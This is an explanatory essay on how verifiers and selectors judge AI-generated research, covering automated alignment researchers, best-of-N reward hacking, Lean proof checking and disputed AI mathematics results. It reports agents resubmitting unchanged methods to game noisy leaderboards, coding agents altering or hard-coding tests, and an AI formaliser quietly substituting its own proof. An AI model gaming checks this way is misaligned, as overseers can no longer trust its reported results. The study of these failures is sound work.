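The candidates in a search can also be research ideas. In a study from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods to correct faults in small language models, and benchmarks selected the best ones. The ten faults were:

- sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief)
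- jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal)
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a leaderboard. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The researchers tested each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps would score 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. A method that brought no improvement on one of the benchmarks would score zero overall. The researchers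 rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's performance on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

The winning methods scored between 26%, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. For each fault, the researchers also had a held-out benchmark, which they kept hidden from the agents. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten faults. The researchers then used the held-out benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations and had not been used in the selection. These methods beat the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length. The gains on the held-out benchmarks also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

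For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety developed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each researcher spent up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea that passed the tests of general ability scored above zero.

Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results of the automated and human researchers as directly comparable, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. They also note that the automated result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. There were only about four human ideas per fault. Even if the automated and human ideas came from the same distribution of quality, the best of 150 would beat the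 best of four about 97% of the time. The paper's chart for deception compares the average of the best automated methods with the average human idea, which also favours the automated side.

Some agents exploited noise in the scores. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported method. The researchers add that their benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that the methods may harm abilities they did not measure.

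### Held-out checks

A held-out check removes the boost that luck gave the winner's score, but it doesn't improve the choice of winner. In the worked example, scoring the winner again with a new, independent error would give 1.8 on average, its true quality, instead of 3.5.

The correction works fully only if the check plays no part in choosing. Picking the best of three finalists by their held-out scores adds some luck, since the highest of three standard normal errors averages 0.85. Using the same check to pick from all 150 methods would add much more, because the highest of 150 averages about 2.6. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to help them choose, so they needed Petri as a second check. In a later experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 correct faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the search used Petri to select methods. The winning method closed 65% of the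 gap, compared with 72% for the released model, but its score did not come from a held-out check.

A check must also make different mistakes from the selector. At the IMO, for example, the outside jury of models overrated the Nemotron proofs about as much as the system itself did.

### Several unlike selectors

Averaging several selectors, like adding a second check, helps less when the selectors share errors. In the worked example, averaging four judges with independent errors raises the winner's true quality from 1.8 to 2.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to about 2.0. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates a candidate by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of a candidate that is that much better, so only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases.

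In experiments, scoring answers with a group of reward models reduces exploitation but doesn't reliably prevent it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups were harder to exploit than single models, especially when their members differed from the start of pretraining rather than only in final training. Some exploits still worked because every model in the group made similar errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found no decline in true reward under best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers when the selector used the group's lowest score or penalised disagreement. When it used a plain average, true reward did decline if a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

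The automated researchers provide related evidence. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

### A limit on N

If true reward peaks and then falls as the number of candidates, N, grows, a system can stop drawing candidates when N is near the peak. The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests increasing N at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons used to train the selector. Finding the actual peak requires a measure of true quality. The researchers had one because another model supplied it, but an open problem has no such measure.

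Other methods keep N large but rely less on the top score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tunes how strongly the system favours high-scoring candidates and reports better results than ordinary best-of-N. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of candidates that look unusual compared with typical responses, and accuracy on GSM8K kept rising as N grew. A correct proof of an open problem might also look unusual, so this penalty could remove it.

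Softer selection, which chooses at random but favours candidates with higher scores, had less effect in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it with 75 candidates. No single setting was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding rule violations, and the paper describes the benefit as modest.

### Retraining the verifier on new failures

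The most direct evidence that retraining a verifier helps comes from prover-verifier games, where verifiers that learned from earlier attacks became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version with no helpful or sneaky roles. They trained the prover only to raise its score, and continued until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. Retraining the verifier on those failures generally made it harder to exploit in the same way, but did not always help against other attacks.

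Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. If a team divides the same total optimisation into k rounds and retrains the model before each one, the final true reward rises by βd log k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances d add up. Even then, retraining reduces only the losses that the β term describes. It doesn't remove the ordinary noise that makes the winner of a fixed pool overrated.

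Retraining also requires recognising the new failures. Kirchner and colleagues could label every sneaky solution automatically because they knew the answers. When a generator produces a false research proof that is convincing in a new way, a mathematician may have to find the error before the verifier can learn from it.

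## Criteria a machine can check

A trained verifier can learn from a new kind of failure only after someone has recognised it. Some criteria avoid this problem because people can state them exactly enough for a program to apply them to any candidate, by running tests, measuring a mathematical object or checking a formal proof. Each check establishes something definite, but often less than people want to know.

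| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gave the expected output on every tested input | Other inputs, and whether the expected outputs are right |
| Score for a construction | The object is valid and achieves that score | Whether a better object exists |
| Lean's proof check | The formal statement follows from the axioms used | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |

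### Tests

As HumanEval and CodeContests showed, tests can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model must fix a reported problem in each task so that the project's tests pass. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A test can do this by requiring, say, a function name that isn't given in the task.

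The other 362 tasks probably have fewer faults, since models failed them less often. Even if all 362 were sound, the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16% of the collection. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of the same type, were also broken. A selector that relied on faulty tests would discard some correct programs and favour programs that happened to meet the unstated requirements.

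Generators can also exploit tests. Yao (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that coding agents sometimes avoid tests, change them or hard-code the expected outputs. Denying the generator access to the tests prevents some of this, but even good tests cover only some of the possible inputs.

A programmer can write a specification, which states what a program must do, and then formally prove that the program meets it for every input. But the program can still be wrong if the specification is wrong or incomplete. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

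### Scored constructions

The answer to some mathematical questions is an object that a program can check and measure. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) look for such objects by having language models write programs, running the programs and giving the best programs back to the models to improve. Whoever poses the problem supplies an *evaluator*, a program that scores each attempt.

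One problem given to FunSearch was to find large cap sets. Here, a cap set is a collection of eight-digit lists, made up of 0s, 1s and 2s, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The model writes a function that gives each of the 6,561 possible lists a priority. The evaluator goes through the lists from highest priority to lowest, adding each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple. The score is the size of the final set. FunSearch found a set of 512 lists, while the largest previously known had 496.

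Anyone can confirm this result without knowing how the model found it. Any two lists form a forbidden triple with exactly one other list, so a program only has to check, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that this third list isn't in the set. This proves that a cap set of 512 lists exists, but not that 512 is the maximum. Failing to find a larger set wouldn't prove that either.

An evaluator also has to be exact, because a long search tends to find candidates that pass only because of the evaluator's errors. AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, so that all of them touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It described the arrangement in whole numbers, so a computer could check the distances exactly. With rounded decimals, the search might have found spheres that overlapped by less than the rounding error.

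### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. This short example proves that every natural number has a larger one:

```lean
theorem has_larger : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ m : Nat, n < m :=
  fun n => ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_add_one n⟩
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists". The statement is between the first colon and the `:=`. The *proof term* follows the `:=`, and here it is a function that takes any n and returns the number n + 1 together with a proof, from Lean's library, that n is less than n + 1.

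Lean treats each statement as a type and a proof of it as a term of that type. The *kernel*, a small program at Lean's core, computes the term's type and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement. People and AI systems seldom write long proof terms directly. They usually use commands called tactics, which build the terms. Neither the tactics nor the AI system has to be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished term however it was produced.

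A proof that passes Lean's check shows that the statement follows from Lean's rules and whatever axioms the proof uses. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, but a file can add others, so someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`. A file containing `sorry` still compiles, with a warning, so people can sketch a long proof before filling in the details. A command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals any use of `sorry`.

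Compiling is therefore too weak a standard, though some claimed proofs don't meet even that. In a discussion of how to advise people who bring Lean proofs to mathematicians, Rute (2025) noted that AI-written ones often didn't compile.

A submission can also prove an easier theorem under the right name, or redefine a term so that the statement means something else. A tool called comparator guards against this by comparing the submission with a challenge file that has `sorry` in place of the proof. It checks that the theorem and the definitions it uses are the same in both, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. Lean's public leaderboard for formalisation uses comparator to judge solutions, and doesn't require them to be readable.

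### Faithful statements

Comparator can't tell whether the challenge itself expresses what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to know whether the square numbers are bounded, meaning that a single number C is at least as large as all of them. The formal statement should be "∃ C, ∀ n, n × n ≤ C". It is false, so it has no proof. But if the author puts the quantifiers in the wrong order, the statement becomes trivially true:

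```lean
theorem squares_bounded : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ C : Nat, n * n ≤ C :=
  fun n => ⟨n * n, Nat.le_refl (n * n)⟩
```

Now C can be different for each n, so the proof sets C = n × n. The kernel and comparator both accept it. The mistake is easy to see here, but many open problems require a single bound that holds in infinitely many cases, and the same mistake among pages of definitions could make one of those problems trivial.

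Statements with such mistakes are likely to be overrepresented among those an AI system proves. Suppose 2% of the statements in a collection of open problems are trivial by mistake, and a system proves 90% of those but only 1% of the rest. About 65% of its proofs would then be of faulty statements, even though the kernel had checked every proof correctly.

Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to defining n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, since every n equals n + 0. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A Lean file can therefore define n this way, set r = 1/(n + 1) and prove that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The kernel accepts the theorem, although no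 number fits the original definition of n.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide in general whether a definition of this type picks out a number, even with a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem. This worst-case result rules out an automatic translator that handles every text faithfully, but it doesn't prevent people or programs from checking particular statements.

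Practical attempts have run into simpler problems. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who inspected the results. One examined a book for which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, and couldn't find a single formalised statement without a fatal error.

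### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

Even when the formal statement is right, a Lean proof may not confirm the written proof that accompanies it. The best-known example involves the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) announced a proof that they don't, because a fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it. OpenAI released both the paper and the Lean code.

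OpenAI's result establishes two of the four statements in the official description of the Navier-Stokes problem. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. So people can disagree about whether a proof settles the question they cared about, even when its formal statement matches the official wording.

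Bastounis and colleagues, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, checked whether the Lean code matched the paper. They picked estimates from the paper, found the closest Lean theorems and compared the statements and proofs by hand. They also asked GPT-6 Astra about the passages that concerned them, and its answers described the same discrepancies. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking.

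They describe two discrepancies. The first is in a lemma that solves a differential equation and bounds the solution's derivatives up to order m. The paper's bound uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The Lean theorem assumes more, so it doesn't establish the paper's bound.

The paper's argument seems sound here. It breaks the input into waves of different frequencies k. Because the input has m + 4 derivatives, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4), up to a constant. Solving the equation removes one of those powers and taking m derivatives removes m more, which leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³. The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, so the sum of such terms is finite for any power above 2. The Lean proof sums terms with a fourth power instead, so it needs one more derivative.

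The other discrepancy is in a bound on how pressure affects the difference between two solutions. The Lean version includes the gradient of that difference, which the paper's bound does not, and its proof uses a different argument. The researchers say the two bounds are hard to compare.

Neither discrepancy reveals an error in the paper, and the researchers make no claim about whether its proof is correct. But the kernel checked only the Lean versions of these steps, which doesn't establish that the written ones are correct. The researchers also don't know how many other steps differ.

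They attribute the mismatch to the way AI systems formalise proofs. A system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the main theorem, and nothing in this process requires the code to follow the written argument. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one. In a small demonstration, the researchers asked Astra to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra used the correct factorisation, and the code compiled. Someone who knew only that the code had compiled might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

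Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof can establish the theorem, but the written proof still needs ordinary review. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch and independent researchers were still checking the solution about a month after its release.

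On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported soon afterwards that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the paper's formal statement matched the real problem. The team also hadn't released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

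### Open problems with answers a program can check

Researchers can avoid translating proofs into Lean by choosing problems whose answers a program can check directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved problems launched in July 2026. According to *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians proposed the problems and an editorial board judged whether they were notable enough. Each problem also had to come with a program that could verify an answer. Most require finding an object that is practical to check but impractical to find by trying every possibility, such as a whole-number solution to a polynomial equation.

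Some of the verifiers provide strong evidence instead of proof. For example, experts believe that factoring certain large integers within a time limit would require a general mathematical breakthrough. A program can easily check whether an AI system has factored them in time, but a few successes don't prove that the system has a method that always works.

This design excludes many important questions, because most mathematical results take the form of written proofs. The problems lean towards combinatorics and number theory, and ask for specific objects or algorithms. Often a program can confirm that a proposed object has the right properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that roughly 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its verifiers could accept. It also warns that AI may be especially well suited to problems of this kind, so success on them may not carry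 over to the rest of mathematics.

Epoch AI tests the verifiers on related problems with known solutions. It also waits for a mathematician to confirm a solution before adding it to the headline results. This confirmation matters partly because Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI had bought access by the time of the launch. A developer with access could run a verifier on many candidates and might find one that passes because of a bug.

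### Should AI systems have to produce formal proofs?

The case for requiring formal proofs is strongest when correct proofs are rare, because most of the proofs that even a strict model judge accepts may then be wrong. If the formal statement matches the original problem and Lean's kernel is sound, Lean accepts no wrong proofs, so a system can keep generating candidates until its compute runs out and return the first one that passes.

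Formal proofs also leave people much less to read. Someone has to check the statement and its definitions, but the kernel checks the proof itself, however long it is. Bastounis and colleagues report that Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines of Lean code. Mathematicians already give these checks considerable weight. When Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the full argument existed only as computer code. Hindustan Times reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was nonetheless 98 or 99% certain it was correct.

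OpenAI has voluntarily met this standard for some results. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model formalised all ten arguments in Lean, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. Its later release of hundreds of manuscripts included formal proofs of only some results.

One objection is that Lean's libraries are too small. The main library, mathlib, contained over two million lines by 2025 and covers much undergraduate and graduate mathematics, as Yao notes, but many research topics still lack basic definitions. The Lean leaderboard accepts problems that need at most about a page of new definitions. Epoch AI decided against using Lean partly to include problems that are hard to formalise today. It also wanted to measure mathematical skill separately from formalisation skill, and worried that AI systems might exploit obscure bugs in Lean.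 AI can write missing definitions, but people then have to check each one for faithfulness.

The time needed to formalise proofs used to be a stronger objection than it is now. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, cites a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a week. At that rate, the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have taken over three years, and probably longer because research papers are harder to formalise. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours. This comparison overstates the improvement, since OpenAI gave only the elapsed time, not the amount of computation, and the code doesn't follow the paper throughout.

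Programs have also become much easier to formalise. Yao tested GPT-5.4 on 423 specifications, asking for a program that met each one and a Lean proof that it did. The model succeeded on 95.0% of the specifications, with up to 50 calls for each. The specifications came with the benchmark, so this result doesn't measure how well the model can write faithful ones itself.

The objection about readability is harder to answer. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help advance the field. Mathematicians also learn from the process of finding a proof. In a discussion of how to treat AI-generated mathematics on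 Lean's online forum (Chow and Tao, 2025), Timothy Chow wanted to focus on whether people could trust a result, not on whether AI had produced it. Terence Tao replied that trying different strategies and learning from failed attempts has value beyond the final text.

People can require a readable proof as well as a formal one. They can write the readable proof after Lean has verified the theorem, so they don't risk spending months on a false result. But Lean's guarantee extends to the readable proof only if its lemmas match theorems in the code, and someone has to check that they do. For the Navier–Stokes paper, Hansen's team had to check this by hand, one estimate at a time.

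## Records from open mathematical problems

When a company claims that its AI system has solved an open problem, the evidence is a record of what the company tried, what it published and what mathematicians concluded after reading it. These records describe real research, which competition problems only imitate. But the people who run the system usually decide what goes into the records, which makes them weaker evidence.

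Judging a selector from a record requires knowing how many problems the system attempted, how many candidates the selector accepted, and how many of the accepted candidates mathematicians found to be correct. These counts give the selector's precision and the share of problems solved. To learn what the selector missed, mathematicians must also grade candidates it rejected. Hardly anyone does this, because selectors are meant to save people that work.

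### The Erdős study

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom launched a website to catalogue them. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, the research agent described earlier, on all 700 problems the site then listed as open. The team had too few experts to read 700 answers, so it relied on Aletheia's own verifier to filter them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers at each stage.

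| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Open problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Responses that its verifier passed | 212 |
| Responses that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct responses | 63 |
| Correct responses to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, some of them partial | 5 |

Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, first read the 212 responses quickly and left 27 for domain experts to examine carefully. The team accepted that some of the quick judgements might be wrong. Since 63 responses were technically correct, the quick reading must have set aside at least 36 correct ones, presumably because they answered the wrong question. Another 12 responses were too ambiguous to mark, in some cases because the problem was open-ended.

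Excluding ambiguous responses, 31.5% of the responses the verifier accepted were technically correct, and 6.5%, or about one in 15, also answered the question Erdős meant. Counting the ambiguous responses as failures lowers these figures to 29.7% and 6.1%.

Aletheia's verifier accepted no solutions to the other 488 problems, and the study reports no grades for them, so nobody knows how many correct solutions it missed. If one in ten of those problems had a correct response, for example, the verifier missed about 49 correct solutions while accepting 63.

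The counts set an upper bound on how much the verifier helped. If each problem is treated as one candidate and the ambiguous ones are left out, the verifier accepted 137 of at most 625 wrong candidates, a false-positive rate of at least 22%. Its acceptance multiplied the odds that a candidate was technically correct by at most 4.6, compared with about 17 for the Nemotron panel on olympiad proofs. Aletheia also rewrites its proofs in response to the verifier's criticism, so the wrong proofs that reached the mathematicians had been through several attempts to remove visible faults.

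Feng and colleagues emphasised these figures on the advice of Terence Tao. They point out that people who argue that AI speeds up mathematics usually present only the successes and leave out the time experts spend checking wrong proofs and searching for earlier proofs.

### Erdős-75

Fifty of the 63 correct responses answered a question that Erdős had not intended. Most often, Aletheia had misread a technical term because nobody had given it the conventions listed on Bloom's site. For example, "convolution" can refer to two ways of combining functions. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left out a condition. Many of the unintended versions were trivial, which is a useful warning sign, but the unintended version of Erdős-75 was hard enough to look like the real question.

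Erdős-75 concerns infinite graphs, which are infinite networks of points with links between some pairs. A graph's chromatic number is the number of colours needed to colour its points so that no two linked points match. An independent set is a group of points with no links among them. The question is whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, while its finite parts are all easy to colour, in the sense that for every ε above zero, every part with n points contains an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points once n is large enough.

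Aletheia correctly answered yes. It used a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020, which provides a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours. Any part of this graph with n points needs at most about log log n colours. In a part coloured with c colours, the most common colour covers at least n/c of the points, and those points form an independent set. log log n grows so slowly that n/log log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε).

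Another of Google's internal models solved a stronger version, in which the independent set must contain a fixed share of the n points. The team later found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi. They struggled to tell from the model's logs whether it had rediscovered the argument or reproduced it from training.

Outside experts then noticed that the question was wrong. The website had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated his own problem there. His 1982 paper and another from 1995 have the right version. The corrected form of the stronger question requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, and the graph in the model's solution has more. Finding the error required knowing what Erdős had written elsewhere, because a Lean proof of the website's wording would have compiled and the wording matched its source.

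### Why the literature search took longest

Feng and colleagues spent the most time finding out whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the intended problem. Checking the proofs took less time. Of the 13 useful responses, five pointed to published solutions, three were correct arguments that the team later found in earlier work, and five seemed to be new. Only two of those five solved a whole problem. The team had once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they and outside experts found more of the relevant literature.

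A proof is a finite text that a reader can check from beginning to end, but an earlier solution could be anywhere, under different terminology, so failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. The answer to Erdős-1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't know they were solving an Erdős problem. Erdős-397 turned out to be a variant of a problem that China used in 2012 to select its olympiad team.

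A problem labeled "open" may also already have a published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his Erdős problems site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

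For these reasons, Feng and colleagues treat their count of new solutions as an upper limit. They think it quite plausible that people found the same results years ago and considered them too minor to publish. They searched Aletheia's reasoning for the rediscovered solutions and found no signs of copying, but a model can also reproduce an argument it learned in training without citing it, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

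### Declining to answer in First Proof

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran an experiment called First Proof. They published ten statements from their own research whose proofs had never appeared in print or online, gave everyone a week to prove them, and then released the solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes this as an informal trial in which the organisers enforced no rules and graded no answers. Each participant could decide how to choose what to submit.

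Aletheia answered six of the ten problems and declined the other four. OpenAI published attempts at all ten and indicated which ones it trusted. It first thought that six were probably correct, but after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by others, it concluded that its proof for problem 2 was wrong, which left five. OpenAI's result reflects the work of both the model and the people who helped it. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and passed material between it and ChatGPT for verification. For some problems, staff also chose the best of a few attempts.

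A system can decline to answer when no candidate reaches a set threshold. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points, and declining scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c). Stroebl and colleagues used a penalty of four points for wrong programs, which gives a threshold of 80%. At an olympiad c is zero, but it is higher in research because a wrong proof can take an expert days to refute.

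A system that can decline therefore needs two scores, one for how many problems it solves and one for how many wrong proofs it gives. Suppose one system answers six problems out of ten and gets five right, while another answers all ten and also gets five right. Both solved half the problems, but the first gave one wrong proof and the second gave five. OpenAI's indications of confidence partly served the same purpose as declining. Publishing all ten attempts also lets mathematicians grade the ones OpenAI didn't trust, which they couldn't do if it had declined those problems.

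Aletheia's work on problem 7 shows how hard the choice can be. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares two of its submissions, one valid and one invalid. The invalid one contained two proofs. One had a well-hidden error about multiplicity, and the other depended on it. The researchers tested a checking agent that ran on GPT-5.4. The agent had trouble refuting the error because counterexamples are hard to find online and were not in the model's memory.

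Experts on problem 7 also assume that certain groups of symmetries are "linear", meaning that matrices can represent them. A checker unaware of this convention may object to the assumption and miss the real error. The researchers removed the dependent proof and stated the convention before testing their agent on the invalid submission, so the test was easier than checking the original.

The First Proof organisers made their second batch a formal benchmark. Between March and June 2026, they tested and graded four systems themselves, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

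### A fixed list and a fixed budget

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports failures as well as successes on a benchmark of 68 unsolved Erdős problems, which Bloom selected as both significant and difficult. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. An attempt succeeded only if it produced a Lean proof or disproof that passed the comparator tool.

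A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. The whole run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. It reported these attempts separately because they followed no fixed protocol. Astra solved five problems across all attempts.

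| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 in all, or more than $44,000 per solution, but a company that published only this table could truthfully say that its model solved five important open problems for less than $1,400 each. The 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Astra made between two and five attempts at most of them, so the failures don't show that it could never solve them.

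The score also depends on the selector. Comparator rejects any argument that the model can't formalise within the budget, even if it is correct. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, on unit distances, took 18 pages, but formalising it took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. Astra may have found correct arguments but run out of budget before formalising them. Wrong proofs are much less of a concern, provided the formal statements match the original problems. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already formalised 50 of the statements. AI formalised the other 18, and Epoch AI was still seeking expert reviews of those when it announced the benchmark.

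### Ten selected results

OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, each with a formal proof. The company called them "a selection" of what an internal version of Astra had achieved. The results included better limits on how tightly spheres can pack in high dimensions and the first example of a non-sofic group, a group that simpler finite objects can't approximate in a particular way.

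OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* takes this as the total for all ten, while Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, takes it as the cost of each. Willison also noticed that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it spent that much on without solving them. The omission could matter a great deal, because in Epoch AI's benchmark run the successful attempts accounted for $465 of the $20,000.

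The missing count of attempts doesn't weaken the formal proofs. The dispute that followed was about credit, and Lean can't check who first had an idea. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented it as new. He described this as research misconduct.

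The complaint about the non-sofic group was milder. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge said the key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those papers in their own, but he objected to the company's publicity claim that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result creative and elementary. OpenAI corrected the claim about progress and said it would make small updates to its paper.

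Feng and colleagues had pointed out the same danger six months earlier and spent most of their effort on it. A few specialists can manage a literature search on ten results, but OpenAI's next release was far larger.

### The release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on GitHub. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model as an evaluation because the model's results on its existing mathematics benchmarks had reached their ceiling. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

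Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took ChatGPT Pro an average of about three hours of thinking. The exceptions include two of the most striking results. One is a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of objects. The other states that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, which is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. People edited the manuscript for this second result to make it readable.

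OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That criterion doesn't explain how OpenAI decided which proofs were correct.

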